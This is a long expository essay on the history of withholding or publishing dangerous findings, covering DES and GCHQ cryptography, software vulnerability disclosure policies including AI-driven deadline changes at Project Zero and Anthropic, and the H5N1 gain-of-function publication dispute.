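In the early 1970s, IBM researchers designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. One of them, Coppersmith (1994), writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that by 1974 the team knew about differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers by comparing how they encrypt pairs of related messages. The designers strengthened DES against it. After discussions with the NSA, they kept their design criteria secret, because publishing them would have revealed the technique and lost the United States an advantage over other countries. Academics began publishing the method in 1990.

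| Discovery | Found in secret | Published by others | Years until others published | Years until official disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key encryption | 1970 (GCHQ) | 1976 | 6 | 27 |
| RSA-type encryption | 1973 (GCHQ) | 1977 | 4 | 24 |
| Diffie–Hellman-type key agreement | 1974 (GCHQ) | 1976 | 2 | 23 |
| Differential cryptanalysis | by 1974 (IBM) | 1990 | 16 | 20 |

All four are cases of independent rediscovery, and Merkle had also reached the idea of public-key cryptography separately from Diffie and Hellman. "Someone else will find it" was true each time, but rediscovery took between two and sixteen years. Sixteen years is long enough for a secret to be valuable to an intelligence agency. GCHQ's secrecy did little to delay public-key cryptography, and GCHQ's inventors lost priority because the methods are named after the Americans and the Israeli who published them.

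IBM's silence also left designers elsewhere unaware that they had to protect their ciphers against differential cryptanalysis. In 1990, academics showed that FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, was vulnerable to it. Because IBM had not explained its design, many people also suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in DES. Coppersmith helped design the cipher and wanted to dispel that suspicion, but the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) likewise finds that some changes suggested by the NSA appear to have strengthened it. Still, the suspicion had some basis. Declassified documents show that the agency pressed IBM for a shorter key, which makes a cipher easier to break, and the two settled on 56 bits. The NSA wanted some encryption to be weak, so researchers had reason to doubt its advice about what was safe to publish.

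### Why voluntary review lasted without closing the field

Most researchers could tolerate the review because they submitted papers to the NSA and the journal at the same time, seldom had to change anything, and could refuse. The NSA could only advise, whereas Breit's wartime committee had told editors whether to print a paper. Some computer scientists still found voluntary submission chilling, but the National Research Council saw no apparent long-term chilling effect on academic research.

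The NSA was less satisfied. Its officials worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get out, because referees would already have the manuscript by the time the agency read it. Hellman pointed out that researchers might give a hundred talks before they submitted anything. But the agency had other ways to limit the spread of strong encryption, including its influence over research grants, national standards and export licences. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the new methods had spread more slowly than he expected, because there was no demand for encryption outside governments, and that less foreign traffic was encrypted than the agency had projected. But Schneier (1996), in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, judged that the RSA inventors' work had arguably done more for foreign cryptography than anything released since.

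The National Research Council described the scheme as still in effect in 1996, though Inman remembered it lasting about a decade before it "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied. In 1982 the field consisted of a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together. That year Rivest and others founded an international association, which by his figures grew to about 1,600 members in 74 countries, with some 200 conference and workshop papers a year and another 600 posted online. Most of those countries had no stake in protecting American intelligence, and businesses everywhere now wanted the encryption that the NSA had hoped to contain.

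## Software vulnerabilities: from full disclosure to deadlines

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the owner did not intend, such as read another user's files or take over the machine. An exploit is a program or set of steps that uses the flaw. Anyone who publishes a vulnerability is announcing a danger, so nearly all of this work is self-flagged. Unlike the physicists of 1939, these researchers can usually tell someone who can remove the danger. The vendor, the company or project that maintains the software, can issue a correction called a patch. People in the field have long disagreed about how to get vendors to issue patches and how long researchers should stay silent in the meantime.

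### Why researchers published everything at once

Full disclosure means publishing all details of a vulnerability without waiting for a fix. Its main outlet in the 1990s was Bugtraq, a mailing list founded in 1993, where members posted flaws and often working exploits. Many had reported flaws privately, only for vendors to ignore them or threaten legal action. A member who signed as Antonomasia (1999) complained in *full disclosure and vendor education* that suppliers knew too little about the flaws in their own code and that the worst of them were "a menace".

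In 2000 Marcus Ranum, who ran a security company, told a security conference that full disclosure did harm. Weld Pond, a member of the Boston hacker group L0pht, welcomed the speech for raising the question of how attackers used published details. But he had no doubt that vendors would have left some problems unfixed for many months if the discoverer had not been about to publish.

Supporters of full disclosure also assumed that other people already knew about the flaws. When a Bugtraq member suggested in 1994 that vendors wanted to keep exploitation details among themselves and the "hard-core" burglars, Walmsley (1994) replied that many more people already knew them. An article from USENIX (1999), an association of computing professionals, argued that if one person has found a flaw, someone else probably has or soon will, so users are better off knowing about it, even without a patch, than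 relying on secrecy. This made sense for Bugtraq's readers, many of whom ran networks and could switch off a vulnerable service, but it did little for customers who had never heard of the list.

Bugtraq's customs were milder than its reputation. In *Protocol*, its moderator, Aleph One (1998), asked members to contact the vendor where possible but let them tell the list at the same time. The next year, in *Administrivia*, Aleph One (1999) recommended giving the vendor one or two weeks to respond and posting the flaw if no reply came.

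Publishing also brought public recognition, which Shepherd (2003), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, explains validated hackers' skills and security firms' services and so gave both a reason to publicise new flaws. Publicising flaws often helped attackers too. The SecurityFocus opinion piece *It's Time to Be Responsible* claimed that many who posted flaws without regard for the consequences cared mainly about the esteem of being first. Merton described the same competition for priority among scientists, though hackers could take part without a degree.

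According to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, a hacker movement called Anti-Security campaigned to stop all disclosure of unknown flaws, arguing that this armed "script kiddies", unskilled attackers who run other people's tools. Lewis and colleagues have the same worry about unskilled attackers in biology.

### Microsoft's case against "information anarchy"

In October 2001, after several worms (programs that spread by themselves between computers) had caused widespread damage, Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's Security Response Center, published the essay *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001). By "information anarchy" he meant the practice of knowingly releasing detailed recipes for attacking a flaw, with no concern for what readers might do with them. He pointed out that each of the recent worms had exploited a flaw for which someone had published such instructions.

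That shows a connection, but it does not show that the worms' creators would have failed without the instructions. Code Red, one of the largest of the worms, spread about a month after Microsoft had released a patch, because too few users had installed it. Publication could therefore hurt people even when the vendor had done its part. The Bugtraq argument focused on lazy vendors and tended to overlook this.

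The trade press was scornful. eWeek's *Killing the Messenger* read Culp as asking security firms to report problems quietly to Microsoft and trust it to fix them promptly, and remarked that the company had a response centre but no prevention centre. Hellnbak (2001), writing for a hacker group, valued a well-informed public over the calm that vendors wanted. Both defended disclosure in general, but Culp's definition covered only instructions for attack. A researcher could accept his point about exploits and still insist on publishing the flaw, which was already the position of a government-funded team in Pittsburgh.

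### How coordinated disclosure works

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a vulnerability to those who can fix it, then publishes after an agreed or fixed delay. The usual sequence has five steps.

1. The researcher sends the vendor a private report that describes the flaw and how to reproduce it.
2. The clock starts. The vendor confirms the flaw, works out which products it affects, and writes and tests a patch.
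3. If the vendor does not answer, or several vendors have the same flaw, the researcher can ask a coordinator for help. The coordinator checks the report, decides whether to take the case and contacts the vendors.
4. The vendor releases the patch, normally with a notice that credits the researcher and gives the flaw a catalogue number.
5. The researcher publishes the technical details, either with the patch, or some weeks later so that users have time to install it, or when the clock runs out without one.

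The best-known coordinator is CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon University. In October 2000 it announced on Bugtraq that it would wait 45 days after the first report of a vulnerability and then publish it, whether or not the vendor had a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). Government Technology reported that CERT/CC would still not publish exploits.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives two reasons for choosing 45 days. Large organisations already find that deadline hard to meet, and a shorter one would not realistically help. But researchers who have no responsible way to publish often feel they must go public on their own to coerce the vendor. CERT/CC publishes sooner when attackers are already using a flaw and later when the fix requires a change to a technical standard. It names the discoverer unless the discoverer objects. Breit's wartime committee also protected its authors' credit,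 but it could not tell them when their papers would appear. CERT/CC gives researchers a date, which a vendor cannot postpone indefinitely by doing nothing.

### Project Zero's 90 days

Google set up Project Zero in 2014 to look for vulnerabilities in widely used software, including its competitors' products. Before that, its researchers had spent more than a decade reporting flaws privately and letting vendors choose the publication date. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took over six months and some never came. The team therefore gave every vendor 90 days to fix a flaw, after which it would publish the details even if no fix was ready. By mid-2025 it had extended the deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. Some of those concerned Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in processor design, for which it waited 216 days.

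By 29 July 2025 the team had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 vulnerabilities and published 95 of them before users could get a patch. It therefore reports that vendors fixed 95.5% on time, but this includes fixes made in a 14-day grace period, which the team introduced in February 2015 for vendors that commit to a date. Of the 1,927 vulnerabilities since then, vendors fixed 1,629 (84.5%) within 90 days and 238 (12.4%) in the grace period, and missed both limits for 60 (3.1%). Subtracting these from the totals shows that vendors missed the deadline for 35 of the 204 earlier vulnerabilities (17%). The share fixed within 90 days has therefore hardly changed, rising from 83% to 84.5%, and most of the apparent improvement in on-time fixes came from the grace period.

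The figures are still better than the waits of six months or more that the team experienced earlier. Project Zero adds that one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. But vendors may have become faster for other reasons, and some have told the team that they prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. Some of Project Zero's gains may therefore have come from vendors delaying fixes for other researchers' bugs.

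Project Zero concedes that publishing an unfixed flaw looks reckless, but argues that it barely helps attackers. A modern attack usually needs a chain of several vulnerabilities, and the team typically publishes only one. Anyone skilled enough to build the rest of the chain could probably find a substitute for the published flaw. Fixes also tend to arrive soon after a missed deadline. The argument depends on the assumption that turning a report into a reliable attack takes a lot of work.

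The team also publishes details after a fix to give defenders knowledge that attackers can get on their own. Attackers compare the old and new versions of a program to find out what a patch repaired, and they have more time for this than the people defending a network. The details let defenders test whether the fix works, and they teach new researchers. But publishing them puts users who have not yet installed the patch at greater risk, so in 2021 the team began to wait 30 days after a fix before publishing.

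In July 2025 it also began announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, the vendor, the product and the date the deadline would expire. Willis (2025) explains that a fix often passes through several companies. The maker of a graphics chip may repair its driver long before a phone manufacturer ships the repair to customers, and with an early notice the manufacturer knows to expect one. Willis argues that the notice doesn't help attackers, because it has no technical content and everyone knows that complex software has flaws. In Bostrom's terms the notice is a small attention hazard, because it points to the affected product.

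### Whether publication makes vendors faster

Researchers who publish flaws to put pressure on vendors expect disclosure to bring patches sooner. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that then ran Bugtraq. They estimated how likely a vendor that had not yet released a patch was to release one at any given moment, before and after the flaw became public. Disclosure raised that likelihood by nearly two and a half times.

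Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing its patch on any given day. The chance that it has released the patch reaches 50% after about 69 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 2.5%, this takes about 27 days. Arora and colleagues also found that open-source projects were faster than companies that keep their code private, and that vendors responded sooner to severe flaws and more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. They found consistent results in a second public data set.

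However, the flaws that became public were not a random sample. Some probably became public because attackers were already using them, which would have hurried the vendor anyway, and others because a patch was nearly ready. Both would make publication look more effective than it was. But the effect is large enough that some of it is probably real, and it agrees with what Weld Pond and Project Zero reported from experience.

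A later study is less favourable to releasing exploits. Kenna Security, which sold vulnerability-management software, and the Cyentia Institute examined 473 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in 2019. In the rare cases where someone released exploit code before a patch existed, attackers gained a 47-day head start over defenders, SC Magazine reported. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* adds that early release did not give companies a sense of urgency about fixing the problem. Attackers had exploited every flaw in the sample, so the study cannot show how often published exploits do no harm. Its results are compatible with those of Arora and colleagues because it looked at security in companies that use software, while they looked at the vendors that write patches. Together, the two results favour CERT/CC's original compromise of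 publishing the flaw on a fixed date but not the exploit.

### Shorter deadlines as AI finds more bugs

In *Policy and Disclosure* (13 November 2026), Silvanovich announced that Project Zero would replace its rules because of AI. The team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in software where it once found a few a year. Attackers have AI help too, so they are more likely to find a flaw before the vendor has fixed it. They can also use a language model to work backwards from a patch to an exploit, so quickly that Silvanovich recommends assuming they need no time. Waiting 30 days after a patch to publish the details therefore gives users a false sense of secrecy.

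Under the new policy, Project Zero counts the days only from the date of the report. The table shows the day Project Zero would publish the details of three imaginary flaws.

| Policy | Patch on day 47 | Patch on day 83 | No patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days plus 30 (2021 to November 2026) | day 77 | day 113 | day 90 |
| 90 days (from 13 November 2026) | day 90 | day 90 | day 90 |
| 60 days (from 2 February 2027) | day 60 | day 60, before the patch | day 60 |
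| 30 days (from 3 January 2028) | day 30, before the patch | day 30, before the patch | day 30 |

The team also abolished the grace period and will now publish whether or not a bug is fixed, partly because it has too many reports to negotiate over each one. It introduced the shorter periods gradually after consulting vendors, who warned that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. The vendors also feared that deadlines would delay work on more serious bugs, and that a vendor that couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying.

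Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public list of its reports, shows how much faster vendors would have to become to meet shorter deadlines. On 3 November 2026 it contained 57 closed reports from that year and six that had passed the deadline without a fix. Of these 63, vendors had closed 54 (86%) within 90 days, 36 (57%) within 60 and 19 (30%) within 30. Another 44 reports were open and within their deadline, 15 of them more than 60 days old. FreeType, an open-source project, closed its reports in four days or less, while Samsung usually took more than two months. Five of the six overdue reports concerned Google's own Android and Pixel products, so on this record Google does not spare itself, although it might profit from embarrassing its rivals.

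Three days after Project Zero's announcement, the AI company Anthropic, which uses its models to find bugs, cut its own period further. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reduces the period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with reports made in January 2027. The company argues that the 90-day custom assumed that people fix bugs at human speed and that nobody else is likely to find the same bug. It says models can now help write patches, and that it is seeing the same bugs being found independently more often. But some maintainers had already missed the 90-day deadline for serious flaws, and Anthropic had given them another 30 days instead of publishing the flaws.

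Companies that find bugs with AI thus both add to the pressure and provide the remedy. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, mention that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview alone found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Somebody has to check each report and repair the code. Anthropic offers maintainers suggested patches, free scanning and an agreed pace of reports. If that help falls short, shorter deadlines will mean that more flaws become public before they are fixed, when attackers can turn a report into an attack more easily. Project Zero's old reason for thinking a missed deadline nearly harmless is therefore weaker. Its new case rests on the likelihood that attackers would have found the flaw anyway, which makes the rate of rediscovery far more important than it was in 2014.

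Others want the people who repair software to have more control. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* that OpenAI published a five-stage plan in October 2026, based on work with the programming language PHP, that lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI is no reason to abandon a process that depends on people and trust. The US government has started a coordination programme called Gold Eagle. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that officials had promised too much, but that the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

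### Bug bounties

A bug bounty is a payment from a vendor for a privately reported vulnerability. Netscape offered one for its browser in 1995, and Mozilla, Google and Microsoft followed between 2004 and 2013. Under full disclosure, a researcher had to publish to gain anything, whereas vendors pay a bounty even if the details are never published. Many programmes require researchers to stay silent until the vendor has a fix or gives permission. Bounties remove much of the reason to publish early, but they also let a vendor pay for silence about a flaw it is in no hurry to repair.

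Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner studied the bug bounty programmes for Chrome and Firefox in 2013. Each had paid out a little under $600,000 over three years, roughly the cost of one full-time security engineer, and had brought in about a quarter of the vulnerabilities fixed in that browser. Vendors evidently got good value. The study did not cover whether the people who reported the vulnerabilities would otherwise have published immediately, sold their exploits or kept quiet.

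AI is also changing how much this work pays. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 Google raised its top reward for Android flaws to $1.5 million and cut its payments for Chrome. Google wanted to direct its money towards serious flaws that automated tools have trouble finding. A researcher who relied on ordinary browser bugs now earns less for keeping them private.

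### Three attempts to stop a paper in court

Vendors can also ask a judge to change a publication date. Three well-known cases, all involving physical cards or keys, ended very differently.

In early 2008 researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen worked out the secret encryption method of the Mifare Classic, a chip in London's Oyster card and the new Dutch public transport card, and found that they could copy cards. In March they informed the Dutch government and the manufacturer, NXP, and planned to present a paper in October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to forbid it. In July the court refused, citing freedom of expression and the public's interest in knowing about the weakness. It held that any damage to NXP came from selling a flawed chip, not from an article about it. Another group had already described part of the method at a hackers' conference in December 2007, so an injunction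 would have protected a secret that was already partly public. The paper appeared in October, seven months after the warning.

Two of the same researchers, Flavio Garcia and Roel Verdult, later studied Megamos Crypto, a chip that stops a car from starting without its key. In late 2012, they and Baris Ege told the manufacturer about the chip's weaknesses, about nine months before they were due to present them in Washington. Volkswagen, which used the chip in several of its brands, asked for a redacted paper, and the researchers refused. In June 2013 the High Court in London granted a temporary injunction. The judge weighed the value of academic speech against the security of millions of cars. He also thought the researchers had probably relied on a leaked trade secret, because they had taken the encryption method from a program sold online whose makers had no obvious right to it. In Nijmegen,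 the team had instead worked from the cards and readers themselves. The Megamos paper came out in August 2015, two years late, after the two sides agreed to remove a single sentence.

The injunction delayed publication by two years, but the researchers were eventually free to publish almost all of their work. Until then, they went without credit for the full result. The delay gave Volkswagen two years in which fewer people knew how to attack its cars, though it could not easily replace the chips in cars it had already sold. But anyone could still buy the program that contained the method, and thieves could learn from news of the injunction that such an attack existed.

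In August 2008, three MIT students were due to speak at the DEF CON hacker conference about the fare cards of Boston's transit authority, which they had examined for a class taught by Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA. Their advertisement began "Want free subway rides for life?", though they said they would leave out key details. They told the authority less than a week before the talk. It sued, and a judge imposed a ten-day restraining order the day before the talk, so the students cancelled. By then the organisers had given thousands of people the slides on a disc, and the authority had attached the students' confidential report, which was more detailed than the slides, to its public court papers. Another judge declined to extend the order on 19 August. The lawsuit was meant to keep the flaw quiet but made it national news, and within months the students were helping the authority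 improve its system.

The two teams of academics had each given a manufacturer more than six months' warning, while the students had given theirs only days. Yet it was the students' details that came out during the lawsuit. The judges gave less weight to the length of the warning than to how the researchers had got their information and how much of it was already public.

### Prosecution, export controls and China's reporting rules

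Researchers have also worried about prosecution. In the United States, a researcher who tests someone else's system without permission may break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which the Boston authority had invoked in its lawsuit. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under that law for good-faith security research, meaning research done to find or correct flaws, in a way intended to avoid harm. The policy does not change the law or bind state prosecutors, and a company can still sue. The policy's effect is hard to measure because prosecutors seldom announce the cases they decide not to bring.

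In 2016, France passed a law protecting researchers who report a flaw, but only if they act in good faith and report it solely to the national cybersecurity agency, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*. The European Union requires manufacturers that sell connected products there to have a coordinated disclosure policy, and to enforce it, by December 2027.

Governments also returned to export controls, which had held up Bernstein's encryption program in the 1990s. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, some forty countries that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, added intrusion software to their list to restrict the sale of hacking tools. Happe and colleagues recount that the wording also threatened routine work, such as sending details of a flaw to a vendor abroad or taking part in a foreign bug bounty. Researchers and bounty companies protested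 between 2015 and 2017, joined by large vendors, which had not sided with researchers over publication dates. The United States declined to adopt the controls as written, and the members narrowed them to leave room for legitimate research.

China went further than these governments in deciding who learns of a flaw first. Under rules that took effect in September 2021, a vendor must report a vulnerability in its products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. Researchers may not publish before a fix is available unless the vendor and the ministry agree, and they may not give an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation other than the vendor. That December the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division for six months. One of the company's engineers had found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in software that much of the internet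 used, and had followed the customs of coordinated disclosure by reporting it to the American foundation that maintained the software.

Security agencies in other countries fear that the ministry passes such reports to China's own hackers, who could use a flaw before the vendor fixes it. Microsoft wrote in 2022 that Chinese state groups had used more previously unknown vulnerabilities in the rules' first year than in the year before, and judged that the rules were a likely reason. It could not trace particular attacks to particular reports.

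## Bird flu made transmissible between mammals, and the rules that followed

In 2011 two laboratories produced strains of the bird flu virus H5N1 that could spread between mammals through the air. Both wanted to publish, and the US government asked them to leave out the details. A new influenza virus can't be countered as quickly as a software flaw can be fixed. The scientists eventually published in full. The dispute affected later experiments more than it affected these papers, because the government began to restrict which experiments it would fund.

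### What the laboratories wanted to know

H5N1 circulates in poultry, and doctors first found it in people in Hong Kong in 1997. By early 2012, according to Scientific American, it had caused fewer than 600 known human infections, but nearly 60% of those patients had died. The true death rate may be lower, since people with mild infections seldom get tested. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from birds. After more than a decade, it still did not spread easily between people, and some virologists suspected that it never would, or that any change that helped it spread would also make it milder.

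Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories at the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo, separately tested whether H5N1 could adapt to spread through the air between mammals. Both used ferrets, which catch and pass on influenza much as people do, and both found that the virus could. This was gain-of-function research, experiments that give an organism a new or stronger property, in this case the ability to spread. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both groups.

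Fouchier announced his result at a conference in September 2011. Science's *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (2012) quotes him as calling it "very bad news, indeed" and saying that the virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu. In November he told the magazine that it was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Kawaoka said nothing in public until January 2012. His dean explained in ScienceWriters' *Two rivals, two strategies* that Kawaoka did not want to put his paper in *Nature* at risk, but conceded that Kawaoka could have discussed the background or the policy questions without doing so.

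Other virologists thought Fouchier had exaggerated. The blog virology.ws blamed scientists for the alarm and objected that a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people.

### Why they wanted to publish

Both groups said their work proved the danger was real. Fouchier told Medical Xpress (2011) that the work should push countries where the virus was widespread, such as Indonesia and Egypt, to do more to prevent a pandemic. Both groups also expected that laboratories monitoring poultry viruses could look for the changes the experiments had identified, and that vaccine developers could prepare for the strains most likely to cause trouble. Kawaoka had held this view for years. Scientific American's *Is Bird Flu Waiting to Explode?* traces it to his study of an earlier poultry outbreak, in which a small genetic change had made a mild virus deadly.

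Of these reasons, only surveillance and vaccines supported publishing in full. A government can learn from a paper's conclusion alone that H5N1 might cause a pandemic, but a laboratory that screens samples needs to know which genetic changes to look for.

The scientists also had careers to consider. Colleagues described them to Enserink as rivals "in a healthy way". Fouchier had his name on almost a dozen papers and reviews in *Science* and a few in *Nature*, and for Kawaoka it was the other way round. But a redacted paper would have given each of them priority and another publication in a leading journal, so the wish for credit does not fully explain why they wanted the details published.

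### The advice to redact

The two manuscripts went to the NSABB, the board that had approved the 1918 influenza paper in 2005. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to explain the purpose of the work and their safety precautions. The US health department agreed and passed the nonbinding advice to the authors and editors.

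The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the board's explanation. The board's members were unanimous and called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences. They feared the details would help someone build a virus that could kill more people than the 1918 pandemic. One member, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, told Science News in *Designer Flu* that health officials could easily control an escaped smallpox or SARS virus, but that influenza "is like having one screen door on your submarine".

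In Bostrom's terms, the board wanted to remove the data hazard and accept the idea hazard. It thought the world should know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, so that governments could prepare. The plan also depended on legitimate researchers receiving the missing details privately, and the government promised to set up a secure way to share them. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, made his journal's cooperation depend largely on that promise.

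### The voluntary pause

On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading influenza researchers announced that they would stop certain H5N1 experiments for 60 days to allow time for an international discussion. The pause covered attempts to make the virus more transmissible in mammals and any work with strains that were already more transmissible. The researchers later extended it until January 2013.

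Joliot-Curie had refused to hold back his results in 1939 partly because he feared that his competitors would not hold back theirs. The influenza researchers avoided this problem because the main laboratories stopped together, and the NIH and other American agencies also agreed to observe the pause. Each group lost about a year of follow-up work, but neither fell behind the other. Their willingness to stop suggests that they took the public's concern seriously, though they may also have hoped to avoid stricter rules.

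### How the board changed its mind

In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, most of them influenza researchers and public health officials. The group heard the authors clarify their results and saw unpublished data. It concluded that the journals should eventually publish both papers in full, after a delay to explain the work to the public and review its safety. The group preferred this to printing redacted versions quickly, because nobody could set up a system for sharing the removed details in time.

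At a meeting in Washington at the end of that month, Fouchier described his virus in much milder terms, which were hard to reconcile with what he had said in the autumn. He said that it did not spread as easily as seasonal flu and that ferrets that caught it through the air had not died. He had reason to sound alarming when presenting a discovery and reassuring when the board was about to review it again, so the data are a better guide than either description.

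The board met on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. The two sides disagreed about Fouchier's paper on these points:

| Question | Majority | Minority |
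|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the paper? | No. The strains did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. | Yes. The strains appeared to spread through the air and to be as harmful as the original virus. |
| Would the details help surveillance? | They might improve monitoring of animals and people, and the choice of vaccine strains. | Not soon. Natural viruses may evolve differently, and existing monitoring would miss a dangerous strain until it had spread. |
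| Would withholding them do harm? | Yes. Other countries might stop cooperating if the United States appeared to hide useful information. | Cooperation matters, but publication would probably bring few benefits in the near term. |

The majority accepted redaction in principle, adding that Fouchier should leave out any further information that would help someone build a strain that was both lethal and airborne. It had decided that this manuscript contained no such information, but the minority disagreed.

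The board had also seen evidence outsiders could not check, including a classified security briefing and what Collins (2012), in *NIH Statement*, calls "highly pertinent but as yet unpublished epidemiologic data" on the virus. Osterholm, who voted against publication, complained in a letter to the NIH that officials had arranged the meeting to produce the result they wanted. The choice of speakers may have influenced some votes, but the board also had better information than in December, when it had judged the original manuscripts without the later clarifications.

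### Why redaction failed

Three months after its promise, the government still had no way to share the missing details. Both sides of the board called such a system a critical need. Officials would have had to decide who qualified, how recipients should protect the information and what would happen if one of them leaked it. American export controls generally exempt openly published research, but they can apply to results shared only with selected foreigners. Freedom-of-information requests might also have forced agencies to release whatever they held.

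Managed access worked for the botulinum strains of 2013 because only a few specialised laboratories needed them. Breit's wartime committee likewise circulated papers among a small group of physicists, nearly all in one country. But those who needed the H5N1 details included health officials and veterinary laboratories throughout Asia and the Middle East. If enough of them had received the details to make surveillance useful, the details would have been hard to keep secure.

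Withholding the details would also have strained a new agreement on sharing viruses. Indonesia had stopped sending H5N1 samples abroad in 2007, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines it could not afford. In May 2011, WHO's member states agreed to share their viruses in return for some of the benefits. That December, WHO warned that H5N1 research must not undermine this agreement. A country that had supplied samples could reasonably object if American officials decided whether it could read the results.

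Some of the information had already spread, because Fouchier had spoken at a conference and editors, reviewers and board members had read the manuscripts. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) gives such early spread as a general reason to assess risks early in a project, since authors have usually discussed a manuscript with colleagues by the time they submit it.

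Even if the redacted details had stayed secret, removing them might have achieved little. Engel-Glatter, in *Dual-use research and the H5N1 bird flu*, argues that repeating such work takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill people acquire in a laboratory, as well as written methods. On this view, a novice could not use the full paper, and an expert would not need it because virology textbooks describe the general techniques. Osterholm and another board member, David Relman, replied that the full results would still save many scientists the work of guessing the steps. Both points can be true, since the people most likely to gain from the details are trained virologists who have never done this kind of experiment. Nobody knows how many of them might want to cause harm.

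Supporters of publication sometimes weakened their own case by arguing both that redaction was futile, because the methods were already in textbooks, and that it would stop other scientists from building on the work. These claims are compatible if only the results were new, but then a person with bad intentions would also learn something from them.

### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from the Dutch government. Officials classed his manuscript as technology with possible military uses, so he could not send it outside the European Union without an export licence. The US State Department had taken a similar view of Bernstein's encryption paper in the 1990s. Fouchier first said he would submit the paper without a licence, then applied for one under protest. The government granted it on 27 April 2012.

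Erasmus Medical Center went to court to establish that Fouchier had not needed a licence. European rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a Dutch district court held that neither exemption applied, because the work had a practical aim and went beyond what others had published. The ruling put scientists in a difficult position, because defending research by its practical value, as Fouchier had done by citing surveillance and vaccines, made it look less like basic research.

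An appeals court annulled the ruling in July 2015 but did not settle whether the government could require a licence. It reasoned that the medical centre no longer had a stake in the question, since it had received the licence and the paper had been published. By then Fouchier's group had published more work on the same virus. National Geographic (2014) reported that some governments still required an export permit before such a paper could be published. The licence had delayed Fouchier's first paper by only a few weeks, but other Dutch virologists now had reason to ask officials before submitting similar papers.

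Kawaoka's paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2012 and Fouchier's in *Science* in June. emptywheel (2012) noted that *Science* devoted a whole issue to H5N1 and let people read it without a subscription. The attempt to restrict the papers had delayed them by about half a year and made them far better known.

### The argument about accidents

The NSABB had mainly considered deliberate misuse. Other critics worried more that one of the new strains would escape, which could happen whether or not anyone published. They worried about publication because it might encourage more laboratories, some with poor safety standards, to take up the work.

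The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, became the best-known of these critics. In 2014 he and Alison Galvani estimated the risk from ten laboratories working on such viruses for ten years. American records suggested about two accidental infections for every 1,000 years of laboratory work at the relevant safety level. Over 100 laboratory-years, the chance of at least one infection is 1 − (1 − 0.002)^100, or about 18%. They cited an estimate that an infected worker would have at least a 10% chance of starting an outbreak that spread widely. Multiplying the two gives a nearly 2% chance that the programme would cause a pandemic.

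Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby then multiplied the risk by the number of people a pandemic might kill. They estimated that each year of this work in one laboratory would cause between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths on average. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how lethal an escaped strain would be in people, but even 2,000 expected deaths a year is extraordinarily high for a research project.

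Fouchier replied that these figures came from ordinary laboratories, while his had extra barriers, vaccinated staff and antiviral drugs. He lowered his risk estimate for each precaution in turn and concluded that his work would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that he had little evidence for the size of these reductions.

His method also assumes that the precautions fail independently and that workers know what they are handling. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) disclosed that it had accidentally sent H5N1 to another laboratory in a sample that should have contained a much milder virus. The recipients had no reason to take special care. One such mistake can cause several precautions to fail at once, so the figure of 33 billion years is not believable. Lipsitch's estimate is cruder but easier to defend, although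 it is based on limited records. The National Academies found few documented accidents in the United States that had seriously harmed people, but it also found that the country had no uniform system for reporting accidents.

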